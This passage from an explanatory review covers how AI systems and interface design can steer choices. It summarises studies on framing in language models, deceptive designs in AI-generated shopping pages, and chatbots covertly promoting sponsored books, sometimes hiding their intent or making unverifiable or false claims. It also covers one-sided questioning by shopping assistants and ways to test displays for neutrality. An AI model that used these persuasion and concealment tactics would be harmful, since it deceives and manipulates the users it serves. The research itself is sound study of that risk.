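The tasks may explain the difference. A model can choose between two gambles by multiplying each payoff by its probability, which gives the same result in either wording. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios had no payoffs to multiply, so the model had to judge how serious each outcome would be. Most real requests for advice are closer to these scenarios. The manager's question can be answered by multiplication only if she supplies *v* and *e*.

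In Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, models chose between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario involving 600 people, the safe option was described either as saving 200 for certain (gain wording) or as letting 400 die for certain (loss wording). The gamble offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In some conditions, the model could first select a few of seven information cards about cost, timing, side effects and similar topics. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option with loss wording than with gain wording.

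| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Extra information seemed to narrow the gap between the two wordings for most of the models, although GPT-4o-mini's gap was as large with four cards as with none. But most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the models chose the safe option more often under both wordings. The researchers also had to change the prompt's format when they added cards, which may explain some of the initial drop in the gap.

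Researchers gave the same scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often with loss wording than with gain wording, but there was no clear difference when they opened more. This is weak evidence that reading more makes people less susceptible to the wording, because the students decided how much to read and always saw the gain scenarios first.

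Loss wording made the models more willing to gamble in these scenarios but more cautious in Zhang and colleagues' test. The results are compatible because the first wording emphasised that people would certainly die under the safe option, while the second emphasised that the proposed action might fail. Loss wording seems to make the models less likely to favour whatever it describes, as it sometimes does with people. A manager who asks a model whether to buy a machine that "gets 3 in 100 forms wrong" may therefore get a more cautious answer than one who asks about a machine that "gets 97 in 100 right", although neither experiment tested probabilities that high.

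### Generated shopping pages

Language models also write code for web pages, including those where people compare and buy products. In two studies in *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,296 generated parts of shopping sites, such as product lists, carts and sign-up forms. They looked for *deceptive designs*, interface features that push users towards something they would not otherwise choose. People trained in interaction design labelled the parts, and a deceptive design counted only if at least two labellers agreed on it.

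The first study covered 1,080 components from four models, and 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design. The rate ranged from 46% for DeepSeek-V3 to 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it varied far more by type of component. All 72 banners advertising deals and 96% of membership sign-up forms had a deceptive design, compared with only 6% of search panels.

Nearly two-thirds of the problems involved the look of the page or missing information. Models often made buttons red or orange to create urgency. Some product lists showed a high average rating without the number of reviews, and some carts had no way to remove an item. In the office example, a similar page might have a large "Upgrade to C" button and no visible way to keep A.

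The 55.8% figure depends on a broad definition of deceptive design. The researchers asked each model to explain its design, and sometimes counted a colour as deceptive because of a claim in the explanation that it would boost sales. A shopper would see the same red button with or without that claim. They also counted sign-up forms with no privacy policy as deceptive, though a real site might put one elsewhere on the page. No shoppers used the components, so the study doesn't measure how many people the designs would have steered.

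The instruction to make each component closely resemble a real shopping site may also have encouraged deceptive designs, since real sites often contain them. This suggests that the models were copying common practice rather than inventing new ways to mislead people. The result is still relevant, because a small business might well give the same instruction.

Chen and colleagues then varied whose interests the instructions emphasised. One version listed business goals, such as maximising sales, order size and time on the site. It contained no request for deception, but 68.3% of the resulting components contained a deceptive design, compared with 52.5% when the instructions mentioned no interests. When the instructions listed usability principles, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks, the rate was 46.7%, which was not significantly lower than 52.5%.

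The second study tested three more instructions on two of the models and six types of component. The table compares the results with those for the matching components from the first study. Each row covers 72 components.

| Instruction | With a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Follow usability principles | 56.9% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
| Avoid six listed kinds of deception | 45.8% |
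| Follow twelve human values, such as privacy and autonomy | 38.9% |

Chen and colleagues call the values instruction the most effective, but the differences between the five rows were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). All of the improvement from that instruction came from Gemini, whose number of components with a problem fell from 22 of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. The Gemini result is promising but needs repeating with more components. Even with this instruction, more than a third of the components still had a problem.

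The evidence that business goals make AI-generated pages more manipulative is much stronger. A company that asks an AI system for higher sales can therefore get a more manipulative page without anyone deciding to manipulate customers.

### Generated charts and plans for approval

When a model draws a chart, it chooses the type, axis range, colours and title, any of which can mislead in the ways described earlier. Asking the model to check the finished image may not catch a misleading choice. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) reports that language models are still weak at recognising misleading charts. It also cites evidence that they have particular trouble with scales and spatial structure, so they may miss a shortened axis.

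When a model draws a chart by writing code, checking the code may be more reliable than checking the image. The starting point of the axis often appears in the code as a number, so ordinary software can flag a bar chart that starts at 96%. It would be harder to detect with software that the chart shows speed when the manager needed the cost of errors.

AI agents may ask the user to approve a plan before they begin a task. Suppose an agent proposes to order C, transfer the office's forms and cancel the present method, with a button marked "Approve". The manager sees one option instead of three, and rejecting it means more work for her. The plan therefore resembles a default, and defaults strongly influenced people's choices in the insurance and pension studies. Those studies didn't involve AI agents, and a manager may examine a $3,000 purchase more carefully than a preselected box. But unless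 the plan mentions B and the values the agent assigned to an hour and an error, she can't tell from it whether C suits her office.

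## How strongly can an AI system steer a choice, and do people notice?

The slants in the previous section mostly appeared without anyone asking for them, but a company that earns money when people pick a particular product has a reason to want a slant. In an experiment on choosing books, most people picked a sponsored book when a chatbot argued for it, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

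### Choosing a book with a chatbot

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books it showed to treat as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

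One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it found five books and put the sponsored one first. In the simplest version, it gave every book its original description. In the other three, it argued for the sponsored book. It did this without disclosure in one version, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels in another, and while trying to hide the promotion in the third.

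| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them but hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The five models had similar effects. The last two rows come from a second experiment, which began two weeks after the first ended. The researchers therefore did not randomly assign people between, for example, the labelled and unlabelled versions, although they recruited both groups in the same way.

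### Position did little and wording did much

Online shops often combine a new interface, a prominent position and persuasive text, so it is hard to tell which one affects sales. The first three rows separate them. Moving from the search page to the chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Adding the chatbot's arguments raised it by another 34 percentage points. With neutral descriptions, 73 people in 100 chose a book that was not sponsored, so the arguments changed the choice of nearly half of those 73.

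Position may have mattered little because the chatbot showed only five books at a time, so people could look at all of them. On a page with hundreds of products, position also determines which ones people see.

Placement also had a small effect in an experiment on AI summaries in search results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock result pages about four debated health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary had attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to its stance than people who saw none. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.10 standard deviations for benefits and 0.17 for harms, but only the shift for harms was significant on its own. Moving the summary had no significant effect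 on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

A summary also gives people information they might not otherwise have read, so the effect of adding one isn't due only to presentation. Moving the same summary up the page is a better test of presentation, and it had a smaller effect than adding the summary.

To find out how the chatbot persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues compared its descriptions of sponsored and other books. When it argued for the sponsored books openly but without labels, the differences were large:

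- *Praise.* Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books.
- *Personal fit.* The chatbot linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often.
- *Caveats.* Warnings and other discouraging remarks were 55 points more common for the other books.
- *Flat descriptions.* The other books were 42 points more likely to get a minimal description. On average, the chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book.

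People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added many more caveats to rival books than to the sponsored one. Flat descriptions of the rivals were the next best predictor, followed by personal fit. Praise didn't predict choices, perhaps because nearly every sponsored book received it. These are correlations, since the chatbot chose its tactics during each conversation. A reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more about it.

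Caveats and short descriptions can be entirely true, but the chatbot also made claims about books' reputations that it couldn't check, and it occasionally said things that were false. It made the uncheckable claims 43 points more often for sponsored books. So we can't tell from the 61.2% how far a chatbot could steer people with true statements alone.

Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive. It wrote more evenly about the books, and the gap in length between descriptions shrank from 67 words to 29. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points but was still twice the share expected by chance.

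### How many people noticed?

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each person by the share of those books that were really sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias or promotion scored zero.

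The score multiplies the share of people who noticed bias by their accuracy in identifying the promoted books. When the chatbot argued for sponsored books without labels, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of their answers about which books it favoured were right, giving a score of 17.9%. When it hid its intent, 14.6% noticed, and 68.0% of their answers were right. Most people never became suspicious, but those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

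The score of 35.1% with labels probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored. The labels were printed beside the books, but the question was about bias. Someone could see a label, decide that the recommendation was fair anyway and answer that she had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

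The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by the margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Labels may therefore help a little, but even a 12-point fall would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book.

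With a label, people can see that someone paid for a book's promotion, but the descriptions of the other four books still omit praise and include caveats. The chatbot promoted the labelled books just as strongly and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

People seem much better at noticing manipulation when they can compare two replies. In Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *The Siren Song of LLMs*, 34 people aged 18 to 29 read eleven pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair contained a deceptive design, and the other answered the same question without it. In one pair, a user asked which colour of light would help her sleep, and the deceptive reply added product links. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised that reply as manipulative.

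That is 91%, compared with the 22.3% who noticed bias in the book experiment. But the interviewers asked directly whether either reply felt manipulative, and the user in the example hadn't asked for products, whereas the book buyers had asked for recommendations and saw only one version of each. Only 17 of the 34 participants noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed needless length, even though they could compare each reply with a neutral one. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not consistently better at spotting the designs.

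### Did the steering leave buyers worse off?

Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their chosen book for $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the five groups did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the chatbot's arguments genuinely convinced people, who would otherwise have given up the sponsored books more readily.

A less impressive explanation is that most people apparently cared little about the book they had chosen, whether or not a chatbot had talked them into it. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar. With about 400 people in each group, the test could also easily have missed a difference of five points.

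The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books. It fell by 3.2 points where the chatbot had only listed them first, and by an insignificant 1.2 points on the search page. Some people may have realised they didn't want the book, and others may have resented the manipulation.

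Choosing the sponsored books at random also limited the possible harm. The five books in each set all came from a search based on the reader's request, so swapping one for another may have made little difference to the reader. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which of several suitable products people choose, but not that it can sell them something unsuitable. A real advertiser might persuade more people by promoting each product to those most likely to want it. But real shoppers may also be harder to steer because they can read reviews elsewhere, whereas the researchers asked participants not to look the books up online.

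The cost of steering also depends on what the buyer's time is worth and what errors cost her. By the earlier cost formulas, an assistant that persuades the office manager to choose C over B costs her $300 a year if an hour is worth $45 and an error costs $50, but nothing if an error costs $25.

### When there is a right answer

Persuasive text had much less effect when people were judging facts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people read short profiles and judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI system's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

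People were not significantly more or less accurate with any of the explanations than with the AI system's prediction alone. But they followed the system more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. This extra reliance seemed to taper off when the explanation used extremely persuasive language, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing.

People still followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. But the explanations seemed to increase reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

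Several differences could explain why persuasion worked so much better for books. In this experiment, the AI system was defending its own prediction rather than a sponsor's product, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. They could also check the explanation against the profile, whereas a reader can't check a claim that a novel is perfect for her until she has read it.

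AI systems can also produce misleading charts on request. In *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026), 48 people first answered questions about accurate charts. One group then saw AI-generated misleading charts, while the other continued with accurate ones. The group shown misleading charts answered 71.9% of the later questions correctly, compared with 88.3% for the other group. Both sets of charts used the same data, and a careful reader could still have worked out the right answers from the misleading ones.

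This experiment tested comprehension in a small group of people, and nobody had to choose between options. The charts appeared without an article or dashboard around them. The result shows that a person who wants a misleading chart can get an effective one from an AI system, but not how often ordinary requests produce misleading charts.

### Framing after a demanding conversation

A conversation can also tire people before they reach the decision. Pilli and Nallur tested this on 548 people in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026). A chatbot first asked some of them easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. It asked others to compare four musicians' fees, ratings and numbers of shows, with each musician described in terms of an earlier one. Everyone then made an unrelated choice, which was worded in one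 of two ways.

Two of the three framing effects were significant only after the demanding conversation. The first came from rewording a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. If 50% of people chose an option under the first wording, the observed effects would mean that about 60% chose it under the second wording after the easy conversation, and 83% after the demanding one. The second came from adding a sustainability message to a choice between public transport and a car. The third, from giving a distance in miles or in minutes, was not significant after either conversation.

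The comparisons may have used up the working memory people need to see past the wording. But in another part of the study, a demanding conversation did not make the 1,100 participants more likely to stick with an existing option. The office manager may be more easily swayed by "97% accurate" after discussing a dozen features with an assistant, but there is no reason to expect every presentation effect to grow.

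### Optimising the wording without lying

A seller who never lies can still choose between many true statements, and an AI system can generate and compare far more of them than a copywriter could. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, describe this kind of choice mathematically. In their model, a seller influences a buyer who is unsure whether a product suits her:

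1. *Framing.* The seller chooses a general description, such as a slogan, that stays the same whether or not the product suits the buyer. It affects how likely she thinks a good fit is, and this effect need not be rational.
2. *Signalling.* The seller commits to a rule for giving out information, such as a test with known pass rates. The buyer sees the result and updates her belief correctly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
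3. *Choice.* The buyer does whatever seems best for her, given what she now believes.

Suppose C suits 30% of offices, and a manager will buy it if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that it suits hers. The supplier offers a suitability check that passes every office C suits, and also a share *q* of those it doesn't. If the manager's belief before the check is *m*, her belief after a pass is

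*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*)

This equals 50% when *q* = *m*/(1 − *m*), so that is the most lenient check that will still persuade her.

| Belief before the check | Unsuitable offices that pass | Offices that buy C | Buyers that C suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 47.5% | 63% |
| 30% (correct) | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 67% | 77% | 39% |

If the slogan "C takes half the time of B" raises managers' belief that C suits their office from 30% to 40%, the supplier can relax the check and sell to 77% of offices instead of 60%. The slogan is true, the offices did pass the check, and the supplier has published the pass rates. But managers whose offices pass think there is a 50% chance that C suits them, when the real chance is 39%.

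In the model, slogans can be false. Banning false ones would only shorten the list the supplier can choose from. The ban would protect managers if every true slogan gave them an accurate impression, but "three times as fast" and "3 errors in every 100 forms" are both true of C and would probably give managers different beliefs.

Dütting and colleagues also prove that optimising the slogan alone can be very difficult. Suppose the supplier can't change a check that passes 43% of unsuitable offices. Everyone who passes will buy C if the slogan leaves managers' belief at 30%, but nobody will if it leaves their belief at 29%, so a tiny error in predicting managers' reactions could ruin the plan. This jump disappears when the supplier can adjust the check to match the slogan, and it would be smaller among real managers, who don't all believe the same thing.

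The researchers used language models to estimate how readers would interpret a slogan and to search for better ones. Whether this works on real customers depends on how well the models predict their reactions. Pilli and Nallur had mixed results when they asked models to predict the choices people made in their experiment, and GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4 models. A company with many customers could avoid relying on such predictions by testing different true descriptions on them and keeping the one that led to the most sales. It might end up with a slanted page even though nobody intended to mislead anyone.

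An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. One pair is more comfortable, the other is better on a second feature, and their battery life is the same. If the assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper may truthfully say comfort, even though she cares most about the feature it left out. The assistant will then recommend the comfortable pair, and its advice will fit everything she has told it.

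Li used simulated shoppers in 40 cases to test whether the questions shoppers are asked can steer a recommendation toward a sponsored product. The final recommender wasn't told which product was sponsored, but it chose that product in 70% of cases after deliberately one-sided questions, compared with 40% after neutral ones. A milder commercial incentive made no difference. The shoppers' preferences were made up, and every case used the same simple pattern of two products and three features. The test shows that one-sided questions can steer a recommendation, but it doesn't show whether shopping assistants ask such questions or whether people would be misled by them.

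### Why slanted advice can look impartial

An advertisement on a search page usually has its own box, which people can learn to skip. A chatbot can answer the question and promote a product in the same sentence, so there is no separate advertisement to notice.

Personal advice also gives reasons based on what the user has said. If the manager mentions that her staff are overworked, an assistant can recommend C because it saves the most time. This sounds attentive to her needs, but a supplier's sales assistant would use the same remark. Criticism of the alternatives can also sound honest, such as a warning that B "may still feel slow at busy times". In the book experiment, such caveats were the tactic most closely associated with choosing a sponsored product.

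Fluent writing may make a weak case sound expert. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot used more confident and less analytical language for sponsored books. People also expect chatbots to be friendly and thorough, so flattery and extra detail don't seem suspicious. Some participants in Shi and colleagues' interviews focused on getting an answer and paid little attention to how the chatbot gave it. Others assumed that a computer had no motive to mislead them, and one described a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact". In Xu and colleagues' search experiment, summaries stressing benefits shifted attitudes more among people who trusted AI more.

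Users also rarely see what the assistant could have said instead. One interviewee found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for giving up medication. After reading the other reply in the interview, which recommended talking to a healthcare provider, she felt deceived by the first.

Checking the final answer may not reveal the slant either. Li had a language model review 20 of the one-sided shopping conversations, and it rated every recommendation consistent with the visible evidence. When it assessed the questions separately, it identified the missing trade-off. An assistant might tell the manager, "Since your staff are overworked, I'd choose C, which takes 40 hours a year instead of B's 80." The figures are correct and the advice follows from what she said, but she wouldn't realise that the assistant had left out the extra $1,500 and the 12 extra errors unless she already knew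 about them.

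## Can a presentation be neutral, and how can that be tested?

In the last example, the assistant slanted its advice by leaving out C's extra cost and errors. Neutral advice is harder to describe. Even a complete table puts one option first and one row at the top, and both can affect what people choose.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) that influencing people's choices through presentation is often unavoidable. Their example is a company cafeteria whose director discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could use the order she thinks is best for the customers, a random order, or the order that would make them as fat as possible, but she has to use some order.

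Requiring people to choose isn't neutral either. If an employer sets no default and requires every employee to say yes or no to a pension, the requirement still affects how many join. Thaler and Sunstein cite research in which more people joined under this rule than when they had to sign up on their own initiative, but fewer than when the employer enrolled them automatically. Some employees would also rather not have to decide.

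Some displays are more slanted than others. In the book experiment, listing sponsored books first had little effect on choices, while the chatbot's arguments changed nearly half of the choices they could have changed. Thaler and Sunstein accept that most people sometimes choose the same option whatever the starting point. If an hour is worth $100 to a manager and an error costs her $50, C saves her $1,900 a year compared with B, so the order of the columns is unlikely to change her mind.

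A website can also shuffle the options for each visitor. Each visitor may still favour the option she sees first, but across all visitors no option gains an advantage from its position.

### Two true charts of the same errors

Suppose a designer draws the accuracy of options B and C, 98% and 97%, as bars on an axis that starts at zero. C's bar is about 1% shorter than B's, so the options look almost identical. She then draws their error rates, 2% and 3%, also on an axis that starts at zero. C's bar is 50% taller than B's, and C looks much worse. Both charts are correct, and a reader can turn either into the other by subtracting its values from 100.

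Neither chart shows how much the difference matters, because that depends on what an error costs. At $45 an hour, the break-even point between B and C is $25 an error. If an error costs $2, C's 12 extra errors cost $24 a year, and the accuracy chart gives roughly the right impression. If an error costs $200, those 12 errors cost $2,400 a year, and the error chart is the better guide.

The designer could print both charts, although the manager might still remember only the more striking one. The chart of yearly error costs suggested earlier would avoid this problem, but to draw it the designer must know what an error costs the office.

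### Four meanings of "neutral"

People who call a display neutral may mean any of four things:

- *No intent to influence.* The designer wasn't trying to move people towards an option.
- *Equal treatment.* Every option gets the same rows, units, space and emphasis.
- *Stable choices.* People choose the same option from any equivalent display, such as the accuracy chart or the error chart.
- *Considered values.* People choose what they would choose if they understood the facts and had thought about what matters to them.

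A page can be neutral in one sense and slanted in another. The table compares three pages the designer could make for the office.

| Page | No intent | Equal treatment | Stable choices | Considered values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with the error rows cut to save space | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full table with accuracy bars, used out of habit | Yes | Yes | Probably not | For some managers |
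| Calculator that highlights the cheapest option | No | No | Yes, if people follow it | Yes, if they enter sound values |

The first page treats the options equally, and describing results as errors instead of accuracy can't affect anyone's choice because the page shows neither. But a manager whose time is worth $45 an hour and whose errors cost $50 would choose C based on that page and lose $300 a year compared with B. The calculator deliberately draws her attention to B, the right option for her.

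Considered values are closest to what most people want from advice, but they are the hardest to measure. Thaler and Sunstein describe a circularity problem: if people's choices depend on the starting point, we can't use those choices to tell which starting point is best. Asking people about their values has the same problem, because the presentation can change what they care about. The manager in the earlier example starts to worry about errors because a page prints them in red.

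One solution is to ask why a reader changed her mind about how serious an error is. If she learned from the page that each error takes an hour to correct, she has a reason to consider errors more serious, however the page presents them. If only the number's colour worried her, the worry should fade when she sees the same number in black. On this view, a display helps someone form a preference when it gives her reasons she still accepts after seeing the same information displayed differently.

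Researchers can also show people the likely outcomes of their choices and check whether they still prefer them. Thaler and Sunstein describe a study in which employees brought in their pension statements and saw the likely retirement income from three unnamed portfolios. One was their own, and the others matched the average and the median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one, which suggests that many had not chosen what they wanted. However, the income figures were also a presentation, and showing the risks in another way might have produced different answers.

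### Is manipulation always hidden?

Philosophers who study manipulation mostly focus on the person doing the influencing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give a prominent account of manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk explains in *(Online) Manipulation* that this means influencing people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, work openly, by offering reasons or by removing every acceptable alternative.

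The account explains how a true statement can manipulate people. A supplier who charts accuracy instead of errors, hoping managers won't notice the difference, tells no lies but hides how the chart influences them. The influence of a graphic warning on a cigarette packet isn't hidden, because smokers can easily tell that the warning is meant to discourage them.

Klenk objects that some manipulation is open. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, an expert in online advertising knows exactly why she is seeing ads for baby products, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

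Klenk also argues that the account makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. If a car buyer notices that a salesman is appealing to his pride, the account implies that no manipulation has taken place, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less observant buyer. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

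Defenders of the account can deal with the observant car buyer by condemning practices that are likely to work by hiding their influence, whether or not a particular victim notices. Their reply about open pressure is less convincing. They can say that such pressure is either impossible to resist, which makes it coercion, or a bad reason that the person chose to act on. But the daughter could have gone to New York, and it seems wrong to say that her father merely gave her a bad reason.

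Klenk himself defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for doing it. This definition doesn't require secrecy. He first called such influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

By this definition, a company manipulates its customers if it tests fifty true descriptions of C and keeps whichever sells best. This is true even if the best seller is a complete and balanced table, because the company would have kept any other description that sold better. *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* raises a related worry that well-meaning people who use AI to influence others may manipulate them unintentionally.

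Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents of young children, for example, often have good reason not to rely on explanations. His definition also implies that one of two identical pages can be manipulative and the other not, depending on why somebody chose each one. The definition can help in judging a company's conduct, but a designer who wants to know whether her page misleads people has to study the page and its readers.

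### What medical standards mean by balance

Medicine has the most developed rules for neutral displays. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, list balanced information as one of 11 core parts of the standards. Under the IPDAS definition, quoted in *Empowering patients in decision-making in radiation oncology*, patient decision aids don't advise people to choose one option over another.

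*Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* found that guidelines for these aids required balance but explained little about what it meant or how to assess it.

Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, recommend using the same format and time period for every option. Otherwise a supplier could truthfully report that B makes 24 errors a year and C makes 3 a month, and a hurried manager might think C was more accurate, although it makes 36 a year. They also advise designers to test formats on the people who will use them, and warn that labels and colours can make numbers easier to interpret but can also introduce bias.

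Consistent formatting doesn't help if an option is missing. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, examined 20 aids drawn at random from an approved IPDAS list. Twelve did not discuss some branches of the decision, and many offered two options when patients had more. The aids often grouped several alternatives under "do not take" or "do not do". Similarly, an office page that asks whether to buy C would combine keeping the present method and buying B into a single "no".

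Developers sometimes ask users whether an aid seems balanced. In studies listed in the balance review, the share who said yes ranged from 16% to 94%. It was 48% and 57% for two aids that didn't show any information side by side, and 71%, 89% and 94% for three that did. The aids covered different decisions and had different users, so the layout may not explain the gap. Users can also miss a slant, as most people did when they judged charts with one-sided titles to be neutral.

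### Which changes to a chart do experts accept?

In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 95 visualization researchers, practitioners and scientists to rate the acceptability of 15 alterations to a three-dimensional image of a teapot, on a scale from 0 to 5. The participants rated the same pictures twice, first as the work of a human and then as the work of an AI system.

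| Alteration, when made by a human | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Moving the camera | 3.38 |
| Smoothing | 3.27 |
| Changing the lighting | 3.19 |
| Moving the data | 1.71 |
| Leaving out a feature | 1.62 |
| Adding a feature | 1.61 |
| Changing the shape | 1.40 |

Borkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the experts cared more about whether a change affected how people would interpret the image than about whether it altered the data. The experts rated smoothing, which alters the data, among the most acceptable changes, and rated blurring the camera's view, which does not, much lower.

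The experts rated every alteration lower when they thought an AI system had made it, though they ranked the alterations in much the same order. In their comments, they assumed that a human designer understood the subject and could answer for the result. Everyone rated the human versions before the AI versions, so the sequence of the questions may have contributed to the gap.

The experts considered it very important to disclose the use of AI, have an expert check the result, and explain what had changed and why. Each scored about 3.4 out of 4, compared with 2.4 for details of the AI process. The experts were also stricter about AI-enhanced images in research papers (0.96 out of 4) than on social media (2.21), where more non-experts would see them.

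The survey covered scientific images rather than charts for comparing products, and expert approval doesn't show how non-experts would react. Smoothing could easily mislead someone choosing a product. For example, if product C made many errors in its first quarter and few afterwards, a smoothed line might hide the training period that a manager needs to plan for.

### The swap test

A more direct way to check a display is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether people's choices change. For B and C, the test could work as follows:

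1. *Write equivalent versions.* Readers must be able to get the same facts from each. Accuracy bars and error bars qualify, but "50% more errors" doesn't unless the page also gives the starting rate.
2. *Swap names and positions.* C's figures appear on the left for half the participants and on the right for the others. Separately, half see those figures under the name "Pro" and half under "Basic".
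3. *Assign people at random.* Each person sees only one version, because anyone who has seen both charts may notice the connection and try to be consistent.
4. *Ask for the choice, then test comprehension.* One question could be how many more errors a year C would make than B. Asking it before the choice might prompt a calculation that people would otherwise skip.
5. *Compare the groups.* The testers look at the share choosing C and the share answering correctly.

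The comprehension questions matter because a bad page can produce stable choices. If the charts are so confusing that everyone ignores them and picks the cheaper option, swapping the charts won't change their choices.

One experiment can test all three swaps. Two formats, two positions and two names make eight versions. For each swap, half the participants see one setting and half see the other, so the testers can use everyone's answers to estimate the effect of each swap.

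### How many people does the test need?

Suppose the testers want to detect a shift from 50% choosing C to 60%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which means that it would detect a real shift of this size four times out of five. With 50% and 60%, the formula gives

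*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The test needs about 770 people altogether, or roughly 96 for each of the eight versions. Smaller shifts require far more.

| Shift in the share choosing C | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | about 90 |
| 50% to 60% | about 385 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 52% | about 9,800 |

The chatbot's arguments in the book experiment had an effect large enough to detect with about 30 people in each group. The effects of colour and position are often only a few points, so a small test will usually miss them.

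Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that a page is neutral. If exactly half of each group of 385 chose C, the true difference could still be about 7 percentage points in either direction. To support a claim of neutrality, the testers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then show that the true difference is smaller. For a limit of 5 points, they would need about 1,700 people in each group, even if the format had no effect.

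The acceptable limit depends on what is at stake. Suppose 10,000 managers use the page, their time is worth $45 an hour, and each error costs $50. A shift of 5 percentage points from B to C would then lead 500 of them to choose the wrong option, at a total cost of $150,000 a year.

### Finding out which version is slanted

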